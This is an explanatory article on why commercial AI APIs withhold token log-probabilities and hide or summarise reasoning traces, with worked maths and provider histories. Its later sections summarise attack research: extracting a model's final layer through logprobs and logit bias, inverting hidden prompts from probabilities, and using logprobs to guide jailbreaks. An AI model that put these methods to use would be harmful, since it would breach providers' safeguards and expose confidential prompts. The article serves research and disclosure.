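# Withheld log-probabilities and hidden reasoning tokens in commercial AI APIs

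## What a language-model API can return and what it can hold back

Companies usually sell access to a language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the company's servers and receive text back. To produce a reply, the model computes a probability for every piece of text it might write next, and many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide how much of the probabilities and reasoning to return. Most leading models now return no probabilities, and either a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

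Withholding log-probabilities and reasoning tokens matters little to a customer who wants an email drafted. It matters more to researchers who test models, because several of their standard methods use one or the other as input. Tracing a single request through the system helps show which methods fail and why.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the customer sends the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is". The server first splits it into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of a word, but it can be smaller than a character. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a worked guide for developers, a blue heart emoji takes up two tokens. Companies split text differently. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing models' outputs, warns that a token in GPT-4o is not the same unit as a token in Gemini 2.0 Flash, so per-token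 figures from the two models are not directly comparable.

The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens or more. Pretend there are three, each a whole word, with logits of 5, 3 and 1. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

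$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here *z* stands for a logit and *p* for the resulting probability. The total in this example is 171.22.

| Candidate | Logit | *e* to that power | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 148.41 | 0.867 | −0.143 |
| Sydney | 3 | 20.09 | 0.117 | −2.143 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 2.72 | 0.016 | −4.143 |

The last column gives the natural logarithm of each probability, called the log-probability or logprob. A logprob of zero means the token is certain, and lower values mean it is less likely. Neighbouring candidates differ by 2 in both logit and logprob, because taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts the same constant (here 5.143) from every logit. The logprobs therefore reveal the gaps between the logits but not their absolute level. For example, logits of 15, 13 and 11 would give the same logprobs.

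Next, a sampler draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The server adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

Customers can sometimes change the probabilities used to draw a token. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would raise Canberra's probability from 0.867 to 0.982, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 0.665. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for its older text-completion service, also describes a "logit bias", a number from −100 to 100 that the customer adds to a chosen token's logit. Adding 2 to Sydney's logit would make Sydney as likely as Canberra.

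Reported log-probabilities may not reflect the sampling temperature. According to a forum answer in *How to get probs directly*, vLLM, an open-source program for running models, computes them from the raw logits before it applies temperature. For example, a user who samples at a temperature of 0.5 could see a log-probability of −0.143, or about 87%, for a word that the sampler picks 98% of the time.

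Since the model runs once per token, the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their log-probabilities. From the summed log-probabilities of a 14-token reply containing the blue heart, OpenAI calculated a joint probability of 72.19%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, is *e* raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and this reply's perplexity is about 1.02.

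### Four levels of disclosure

At the most open level, an API returns the full distribution, meaning a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can get this. vLLM returns it with one setting, and can instead return log-probabilities for up to 128 tokens that the user names, which is useful when only the letters A to D matter.

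Commercial APIs that return log-probabilities often return them only for the *k* most likely tokens (top-k log-probabilities). OpenAI capped *k* at 5 for its completion service but always added the sampled token, so a list could have six entries when that token was outside the top five. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on hiding a detectable statistical mark in a model's output, reports that commercial APIs commonly return at most 20 entries, fewer than the 40 its own detector uses.

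Truncation removes little information when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, but a good deal when the probability is spread over dozens of possible answers. For example, OpenAI used a small model to classify the headline "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut" into one of four categories and requested the top two tokens. "Art" had 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. The remaining 1.38% belonged to unlisted tokens, so none of them could have had more than that.

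*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) has models answer with numbers and adds up the probability of all valid answers in the top five. It excludes cases where the sum is below 0.90 from any analysis that needs the whole distribution. It also reassembles answers that span two tokens. If a model writes "23" as "2" and then "3", the probability of 23 is the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" given "2". The paper counts "2" as a complete answer only if the next token ends the reply. Otherwise, the probability of 2 would include the probability of answers such as 20 or 27.

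That multiplication is limited because each list covers only the path the sampler took. If a reply began with "2", the API returns probabilities for the second digit after "2" but not after "3".

A narrower setting returns the log-probability of the chosen token and no alternatives. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the GPT-5.4 series returns a valid figure for the sampled token but an empty list of alternatives. In the Australian example, the customer would see −0.143 for Canberra and could infer that 13.3% of the probability went elsewhere, but could not tell whether Sydney took most of it. This is enough to calculate the perplexity of the model's own reply, but not to compare answers.

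Flagship models now usually return only text. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that among the GPT, Claude and Gemini flagships, only the GPT family still returns log-probabilities. Customers can still estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes this as a fallback that is less efficient than reading the probabilities from a single pass.

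Without log-probabilities, a caller needs about 1,100 calls to estimate Canberra's probability of 0.867 to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. After 100 calls, there is still a one-in-five chance that Melbourne has never come up. Some probabilities may be impossible to estimate with any number of calls. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, the company's newer models by default draw only from the most likely tokens that together hold 99% of the probability, and the API rejects attempts to widen the pool.

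### Probabilities for text the customer supplies

An API can also return prompt log-probabilities, which cover the text that the customer sent in. It can offer these without log-probabilities for the tokens that the model generated, or the other way around.

The model computes log-probabilities for both prompt and output tokens. As it processes a prompt, it produces a distribution over the next token at every position. Ordinary generation needs only the distribution at the last position, so the server can discard the rest. Serving programs therefore treat log-probabilities for prompt tokens and output tokens as separate options. vLLM has a setting for each, and NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* describes the same split for raw logits in the company's own serving software.

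Prompt log-probabilities let customers score text they choose, while output log-probabilities cover only what the model generates. A customer can submit "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and compare the scores of the last word, or submit a page from a published exam and see how probable each token is under the model. Generated output is a poor substitute for the exam page because it will soon diverge from the exam's wording. A forum answer in *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?* lists the main uses as perplexity, scoring completions and multiple-choice evaluation.

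OpenAI's completion service once returned log-probabilities for text that the customer supplied. An option named "echo" returned the prompt along with the completion. With log-probabilities also switched on, the service returned one for every prompt token except the first, which has nothing before it to predict it from. A customer who set the completion length to zero could therefore score a text without generating any more. OpenAI later withdrew the combination of echo and log-probabilities from its newer models.

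In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly various pieces of evidence, some from untrusted sources, push a model towards a fixed action, such as sending an email to a given address. Their score requires the probability of every token in that action, whether or not the model would have chosen it, so they ran the main experiments on open-weight models. For two closed OpenAI models, where they couldn't get these probabilities, they used a forced-choice question instead. It distinguished high scores from low ones on GPT-4o-mini but not on GPT-4o.

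### Models that write out their working

Reasoning models generate reasoning tokens before they write a reply. In these tokens, they break the problem down, try approaches and check results. OpenAI says a response usually uses anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

The model generates its reasoning in the same loop as before. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) illustrates this with gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model emits a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, writes its working there as ordinary text, then closes the channel and opens another for the final answer. Software on the server detects the markers and separates the working and the answer into two streams, so a provider can hide the working by choosing not to forward that stream.

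The model's answer follows its reasoning in the text, so the answer's log-probability is conditional on that reasoning. Suppose that a model reasons its way to option B in 70% of its attempts at a question and to option C in the other 30%, and that its answer agrees with its reasoning 99% of the time. In a single attempt where the reasoning favours B, the log-probability of B corresponds to a probability of 0.99. The model's overall probability of answering B is 0.696 (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01), and estimating it takes many attempts even when the API returns every log-probability for the answer.

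An API can return a model's reasoning in several forms. The fullest is the reasoning trace, the complete text of the reasoning tokens. *Thinking Mode*, documentation from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes separate fields for the trace and the answer. More often, the customer gets a reasoning summary. At Anthropic, a different model from the one the customer requested writes the summary, and no setting returns the original trace.

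Encryption lets a provider hide a model's reasoning from the customer and still return it to the model in later requests. A model in the middle of a long task needs its earlier reasoning, but the provider may not be storing the conversation. The server therefore sends the customer an encrypted copy, the customer's program sends it back with the next request, and the server decrypts it for the model. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes such a copy as present in every reasoning step, even when the summary is empty. The customer can store the copy but cannot read or usefully edit it. Anthropic ignores any text added to the blank summary field next to the encrypted copy, and OpenAI drops the encrypted reasoning when a customer switches to a different model family.

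The most limited form of disclosure is a count of the reasoning tokens. Google gives a sample response with 62 input tokens, 171 answer tokens and 297 reasoning tokens, for a total of 530. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, not the summary. At OpenAI, a request can reach its length limit during the reasoning, and the customer then pays without receiving a visible answer.

The sketch below puts the pieces together. The field names are simplified and the values invented.

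```
prompt
  prompt_logprobs    none, -5.2, -0.4, ...      one per token sent in
reasoning
  trace              "Sydney is larger, but..." the full working
  summary            "Recalling the capital"    condensed account
  encrypted          "gAAAAABo7x..."            unreadable copy to send back
answer
  text               "Canberra"                 the visible reply
  logprob            -0.002                     for the token drawn
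  top_logprobs       Canberra -0.002            the k likeliest tokens,
                     Sydney   -6.4              here with k = 2
usage
  input_tokens       12                         length of the prompt
  output_tokens      190                        reasoning plus answer
  reasoning_tokens   184                        the reasoning part alone
```

Actual responses leave many of these fields empty. OpenAI shows developers a sample reply about the capital of France that contains a summary, the answer and an empty list where the log-probabilities would go.

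Each measurement needs different lines of the sketch:

| Measurement | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring of multiple-choice questions | Prompt log-probabilities for each answer option, or a top-k list long enough to include every option's letter |
| Calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) | The model's probability for its answer, over many questions with known answers |
| Contamination detection (test questions in the training data) | Prompt log-probabilities for every token of the test text |
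| Reading a model's reasoning | The full reasoning trace |
| Checking which model the provider served | Log-probabilities for fixed prompts, or many sampled replies, to compare with a trusted copy |
| Checking the bill | The reasoning trace, or a count of its tokens that the customer can verify |

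## How and why providers restrict token probabilities

OpenAI opened its first commercial API in June 2020 with its GPT-3 models. From the start, customers could request log-probabilities for any completion, and the echo option let them score their own text as well.

OpenAI narrowed this access in 2023. The chat API it launched that March with gpt-3.5-turbo returned no log-probabilities, either for that model or for GPT-4. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter, Xu and colleagues, 2023) grades a text by averaging the possible scores, each weighted by the probability the model gives it. Because GPT-4 did not return these probabilities, *G-Eval* estimated them by drawing 20 answers to each question. In the same year, OpenAI stopped customers from combining echo with log-probabilities on its newer completion models.

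OpenAI made log-probabilities available for its chat models in December 2023, a month after announcing them at its developer conference. It suggested search autocomplete as a use. The API at first returned up to five alternatives for each token, and OpenAI later raised the limit to 20.

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024 without log-probabilities, and a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that no later reasoning model had them either. The exclusion mattered more once GPT-5, also a reasoning model, succeeded GPT-4o in August 2025. The developer who started the thread had been using log-probabilities to judge how far to trust answers drawn from retrieved documents, and lost them on moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini. According to the same thread, even gpt-5-chat, which does not reason, returned none, so reasoning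 can't be the whole explanation for the exclusion.

### A partial return at OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI let customers set GPT-5.1's reasoning effort to "none", and log-probabilities became available again in that mode, but they did not work reliably. One user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* sent the same series of requests to four models. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 returned only one, and produced a server error when the user asked for more. Another user later found that GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed.

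Another gap affected classification, where log-probabilities are especially useful. Developers often use a feature called structured outputs to make a model answer in a fixed format, such as one label from a list. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer shows that GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities for a short free-text reply but an empty list once structured outputs were on. GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities in both cases.

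Hsiao, whose September 2026 paper compares ways of getting a confidence score from a model, tabulates what the main closed models offered:

| Model | Release | Log-probabilities | Most alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Depends on settings | 5 |
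| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Depends on settings | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | |
| All Claude models | | No | |

The cap of five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 doesn't quite match what forum users reported, which ranged from one alternative to an accepted request for 20. OpenAI seems to have changed the behaviour over time without announcing it, so researchers who rely on the feature have to test it on the day they use it.

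OpenAI kept the same rule for its next generation of models. Its guide *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the log-probability parameters from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The guide describes GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's most intelligent model and places GPT-6.1 Sol just below it, so the top two models in the guide provide no log-probabilities. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026. If that model also lacks the "none" setting, it provides no log-probabilities under the same rule.

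For the other three, the token probabilities available at "none" describe the model answering without reasoning first, while most people who use it for hard problems let it reason. An accuracy or confidence figure measured at "none" may therefore not hold for the model at its default setting.

### Gemini, by model and endpoint

Whether Google provides log-probabilities depends on the model, the month and the endpoint (the address to which a customer sends requests). The two main endpoints are the Gemini API, which developers can use with a simple key, and Vertex AI, part of Google's cloud business. Access was already erratic with Gemini 1.5. A user in *Get logprobs at output token level* hit a daily cap on log-probability requests after three calls.

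In July 2025 Google made log-probabilities an official feature of Vertex AI. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a post on Google's developer blog, explained how to get up to 20 alternatives per token. Dong, who works in developer relations at Google, recommended using them to send ambiguous classifications to a human reviewer and to check whether retrieved documents support an answer.

Three months later, the Gemini API began rejecting such requests for the 2.5 models. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* noticed the change around October 24 and found no announcement. One got the same data by switching to Vertex AI.

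Vertex AI continued to return log-probabilities for the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until Google turned them off. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that requests for both models worked one day and failed the next. This must have happened after February 19, 2026, when Google released the 3.1 Pro preview, according to its release notes. The simultaneous cutoff probably explains why Hsiao's paper dates the withdrawal to 3.1 Pro in the main text but to 3.0 Pro in the table.

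In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the lack of log-probabilities in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash was a bug. The reply was that the 3.x models no longer return them and that this was working as intended.

| Model | Gemini API | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Stopped in October 2025 | Yes, up to 20 alternatives |
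| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews | No | Yes, until early 2026 |
| Later 3.x models, such as 3.6 Flash | No | No |
| Gemini 4 | No sign of a return | No sign of a return |

The entry for Gemini 4 rests on indirect evidence. Google Cloud's migration guide lists the parameters that customers must remove when they move to Gemini 4, including temperature, and does not mention log-probabilities. But customers moving from the 3.x models had no log-probability parameters to remove, so the guide would not have needed to list any for them.

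Some 2026 papers still describe Gemini as returning log-probabilities. *LLMbench*, from April, lists "version 2.0 and later" and uses Gemini 2.0 Flash in its demonstrations. That model did return log-probabilities, but Google shut it down on June 1. Google Cloud's API reference can lead readers to the same mistake because it still contains the two log-probability fields. Those fields belong to a request format that many models share, and a model can reject a field that the format allows. Two other ways of calling Gemini have lacked the fields altogether. Users found them missing from the newer Interactions API, as recorded in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. Jiri_Podivin learned from a forum reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that they were also missing from Gemini's OpenAI-compatible endpoint.

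The remaining route, Gemini 2.5 on Vertex AI, is closing. Google Cloud promised to keep 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash available only until October 16, 2026. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer cites a notice that 2.5 Flash would move into "Extended Lifecycle Access" that month. Since September 18, Google has restricted the 2.5 models on the Gemini API to people who were already using them. A study designed in December 2026 around Gemini's log-probabilities would depend on a model that Google may retire before the study ends.

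### Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral

Anthropic has never provided log-probabilities for Claude. According to its documentation, the endpoint it offers for requests written for OpenAI's models ignores the log-probability settings, so a program that asks for log-probabilities gets an ordinary reply without them.

Smaller providers' policies varied in 2025. The API reference of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described log-probabilities for Grok with up to eight alternatives per token. DeepSeek returned up to 20 alternatives for its ordinary chat model but, like OpenAI, did not provide log-probabilities for its reasoning model, where requesting them produced an error. Mistral, a French developer, had no log-probability setting in its chat API. The companies' newest models may differ from these 2025 pages, and the Gemini case shows that a field in a reference page is weak evidence of what a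 model returns.

The API policy matters less for DeepSeek and Mistral, because both publish the weights of major models for others to run. Hsiao, for example, classifies Mistral Large 3 as open-weight.

### What providers have said

None of the notices above gives a reason. The Google forum reply only confirms a decision. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide lists log-probabilities among the unsupported parameters, and the error message for its earlier reasoning models stated only that those models do not support log-probabilities.

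In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size and architecture. Its terms of use also forbid customers to reverse-engineer its models or use their output to build competing ones. Log-probabilities can help with both, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to one demonstration of this by researchers.

### How logits reveal a model's width

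The case rests on a fact about the last step of a language model. Before it scores the next token, the model has condensed everything it has read into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list, *d*, is the model's width. The final layer turns the hidden state *h* into logits by multiplying it by a fixed matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and *d* columns:

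$$z = Wh$$

A vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens while *d* is only a few thousand, so a few thousand numbers determine all 100,000 logits.

A toy model makes the consequence visible. Give it four tokens, A to D, and a hidden state of two numbers. Its matrix sets A's logit to the first number, B's to the second, C's to their sum and D's to the first minus the second. Three different prompts might produce these logits:

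| Hidden state | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who sees only the logits can check that the third row equals 0.8 times the first minus 0.4 times the second. Any further prompt would also give a weighted sum of the first two rows. A table's rank is its number of independent rows. Here the rank stays at 2 however many prompts the observer adds, so the observer learns that the hidden state has two numbers.

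In a full-size model, a matrix built from many logit vectors likewise has rank at most *d*, the model's width. The rank grows with each new vector until it reaches that limit. Log-probabilities work nearly as well as logits because they differ only by one constant per position. That constant raises the rank by at most one and cancels out when the observer compares tokens at the same position.

The independent rows also span the same space as the columns of *W*, which determines *W* except for an unknown change of coordinates in the hidden state. An outsider can therefore recover one complete layer of the model in an equivalent form.

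### What researchers recovered in 2024

Two groups published this idea within days of each other in March 2024. Commercial APIs returned only a few log-probabilities per position, not the full logit vector. But OpenAI's logit bias setting could change which tokens appeared in that short list, so using the two features together exposed much more than either did alone.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), for under $20. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, ada's final layer holds about 51 million numbers. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its full final layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting any layer, confirmed their results with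 the company and then deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the width of an OpenAI model at about 4,096 and put the cost of obtaining the estimate at under $1,000. OpenAI had kept the model's size secret, but known models of that width tend to have around 7 billion parameters. This is weak evidence of its size, because some models contain many parallel blocks and run only a few for each token, which makes their width a poor guide to their total size. Finlayson and colleagues also saw a benefit for customers, who could use the leak to identify a model or notice that a provider had changed it, because each model's logits lie in a space characteristic of that model.

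Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and report that OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs in response. They describe the changes only in general terms. At OpenAI, the visible change was that a customer's logit bias no longer affected the reported log-probabilities. Customers could still use both features, and OpenAI continued to return up to 20 alternatives for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

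In this case, a documented threat led to a narrow, documented restriction, and the rank argument gives little reason to go further. Suppose an API returns five log-probabilities per position and the customer cannot change which five. A hidden state with thousands of numbers can reproduce almost any five values, whatever *W* is, so the list reveals almost nothing about *W* or its width. Twenty values reveal little more when the width is 4,096.

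Removing log-probabilities alone wouldn't have prevented extraction either. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attack could work without them, at roughly ten times the cost, if the customer controlled the logit bias, which made the bias the more dangerous of the two features. The risk of extraction explains why providers became wary of exposing raw numbers, perhaps including numbers with no known attack yet. It doesn't explain why Gemini 3 returns no log-probabilities where Gemini 2.5 returned 20.

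### Distillation

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, gives providers a commercial reason to withhold probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explain why a student model can learn more from a full set of probabilities than from a single answer. An image classifier given a photo of a BMW may assign a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The student can learn something from that difference about how the categories relate, which it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

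In one experiment, a speech recognizer trained on all the data classified 58.9% of test frames correctly. A model trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5% correctly. A model trained on the same 3% classified 57.0% correctly when its targets were the first recognizer's probabilities instead of the labels.

That experiment used probabilities for every category. Probabilities for only five or 20 tokens give less information, though often not much less. Copying a model from its API is also harder when the student model splits text differently, because the original model's token probabilities do not map neatly onto the student's tokens.

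Much of a model's behavior can be copied from its text alone. In March 2023 a Stanford group built Alpaca, a model that followed instructions, by training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Generating the examples cost under $500. The group used no log-probabilities, although text-davinci-003 offered them. Removing probabilities therefore makes copying less efficient but doesn't prevent the main method, which is training on text. For reasoning models, the written reasoning is a much richer source for a copier than five log-probabilities per token.

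Preventing distillation fits as a motive for OpenAI, whose most capable models return no log-probabilities and whose cheaper models can return some. It fits Google less well, because Google removed log-probabilities from its inexpensive Flash models too, while still selling the older 2.5 Pro with them.

### Cost and complexity

Computing log-probabilities takes little extra work because the model has already scored every token. Sending them adds more overhead. If each entry in a reply takes about 80 bytes, 20 alternatives for each of 500 tokens come to 800 kilobytes, compared with about two kilobytes for the text.

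Log-probabilities also interfere with methods that speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. An earlier version of vLLM switched log-probabilities off by default in this mode because skipping the calculation reduced delay. A provider serving millions of requests has reason to do the same, and it must also test every new feature with log-probabilities on. The server errors with GPT-5.2 and the empty lists under structured outputs seem to have occurred because nobody made this testing a priority.

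A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* guesses that OpenAI had been producing the reported log-probabilities with a separate calculation that hid special tokens and masked some low-ranked ones, and that it later dropped this calculation. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Costs of this kind would explain a quota or a surcharge. Google has used a daily quota on log-probability requests, and Google Cloud's list of API errors includes one for reaching it. Costs explain less well why Google withdrew log-probabilities from the Gemini 3 previews, since the feature was already working there.

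### Leaks, jailbreaks and sampling controls

Outsiders can point to other motives, such as keeping prompts hidden. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities a language model assigned to the next token. It recovered 27% of prompts exactly on Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model. Many businesses put confidential instructions before the user's text and would not want customers to reconstruct them.

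This might also help explain why OpenAI and DeepSeek withheld log-probabilities specifically when a model reasons. The hidden reasoning comes before the answer, just as a hidden prompt does, so the answer's probabilities contain some information about it. Neither company has given this as its reason, and the published result depends on many more probabilities than a top-five list contains.

Log-probabilities can also help people make a model break its rules. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used them to tell whether a change to a prompt had brought a model closer to complying with a harmful request. They also broke every Claude model they tried using methods that didn't need log-probabilities, so withholding them removes a convenient signal but does not secure the model.

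The timing fits at least as well with a more mundane explanation, that both companies have been withdrawing low-level controls in general. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide groups log-probabilities with temperature and another sampling setting, and customers must remove all of them whenever the model reasons. Google has deprecated its sampling settings for the 3.x models on the grounds that the model manages its own sampling, and tells customers to delete them for Gemini 4. The companies may have removed log-probabilities as part of this wider withdrawal, since few paying customers used them and some attackers did.

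None of these reasons is a strong argument against the smallest useful disclosure, which is the log-probability of the chosen token with no alternatives. This would add about 40 kilobytes to a 500-token reply. Nobody could use the rank argument to infer the model's width from it, and it would add little for a copier who already has the text. OpenAI has returned exactly this from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. Neither OpenAI nor Google has publicly explained why its strongest models cannot return this number for each token in the final answer.

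## How and why providers hide or summarize reasoning

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, starting with the preview in September 2024. It has never properly explained why its reasoning models return no log-probabilities, but it did explain this decision. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the model, cited user experience, competitive advantage and the reasoning trace's value for monitoring the model. OpenAI argued that a trace is informative only if the model isn't trained to make it look acceptable, and it did not want customers to read a trace without that training. It admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages and said it had tried to teach the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answers.

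ChatGPT users saw a summary of o1's reasoning, while API customers saw only the answer but were still billed for the hidden tokens. On the day o1 was released, Simon Willison, an independent developer, objected that developers need to see how a model has handled a complex prompt. Within a week, users who had asked o1 about its reasoning reported that OpenAI had sent them emails threatening to cut off their access.

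### Visible reasoning in early 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1, and showed its complete trace in the app and the API. It also published the weights under a licence that lets anyone train other models on R1's output. Two weeks later OpenAI made the summaries for its o3-mini more detailed but still did not show the trace.

Anthropic showed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it launched the model in February 2025. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), it argued that visible reasoning helps users check answers and helps researchers look for signs of deception. It also warned that the thoughts could be wrong or half-formed, that attackers could study them to find ways around the model's rules, and that a model might start to think differently if it learned its thoughts were displayed. Anthropic called the display a research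 preview and did not promise to continue it.

Anthropic showed Claude's full thinking for only one model generation. According to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, an AWS page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and the Claude 4 models returned a summary. The change was small at first. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it said that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need condensing, and that customers who needed the raw text could ask its sales team for access.

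Google made a similar change the same week. It replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in AI Studio, its website for trying out Gemini. Developers on Google's forum called this a regression because they had used the raw text to find where a prompt went wrong. API customers gained slightly, because Google began returning the summaries through the API too.

xAI was less consistent. At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Elon Musk said that the app obscured some of the model's thoughts to stop rivals copying it. The API returned the trace of the smaller Grok 3 mini but not that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July.

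### What customers can read in late 2026

Anthropic's current documentation is stricter than its 2025 policy. Anthropic offers three display settings, and none of them returns the raw trace:

| Setting | What the customer can read | Where it is the default |
|---|---|---|
| "summarized" | A summary written by a different model | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models |
| "omitted" | Nothing | Claude Opus 4.7 and newer models |
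| "updates" (in beta) | Short progress notes that some models write between steps of a task | Nowhere |

A program written for an older Claude model may therefore receive a blank reasoning field after an upgrade, with no error message, unless the customer changes it to request the summary. Anthropic says "omitted" saves time because the answer starts to arrive sooner. On its older models, the first few lines of the summary are more detailed than the rest, and Anthropic recommends using them to refine prompts. Claude Mythos Preview, an early member of the newer group, condenses its reasoning from the first token.

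Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reject any request to switch off reasoning, so customers can't avoid hidden reasoning that way. These models may still answer a simple question without reasoning. Customers can tell whether the model reasoned, because the reply contains an empty reasoning block only if it did.

Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may not work either. Anthropic warns that six models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, might refuse such a request, and the API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic tells customers to read the summary instead.

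A safeguard that blocks requests for the hidden trace could affect test scores. Many test prompts tell a model to reason step by step in its reply, and the safeguard could mistake this for a request for the trace. A researcher whose program ignores the refusal label would then record the refusal as a wrong answer.

OpenAI and Google also return summaries rather than traces for their commercial models, and only when the customer asks for them. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, collected summaries from three smaller or mid-range models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's were the most concise and GPT-5 mini's the most verbose, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's often described the model checking its work. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that when the API returned a summary for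 GPT-5.4 mini, its median length was about 592 tokens, and the trace behind it was typically about four times as long.

Anyone who runs an open-weight Chinese model such as DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking can still read the whole reasoning trace, and DeepSeek's own API returns it too. OpenAI hides reasoning in its commercial products, but users can read the full trace of its open-weight gpt-oss, released in August 2025.

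### The stated reasons

Providers most often cite distillation, the training of a student model on another model's output, as their reason for hiding reasoning. A trace can teach the student much more than an answer can. The answer to a mathematics problem may be one number, while the trace shows how to break the problem down, which approaches fail and how to check a result. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on examples written by R1 solved 72.6% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

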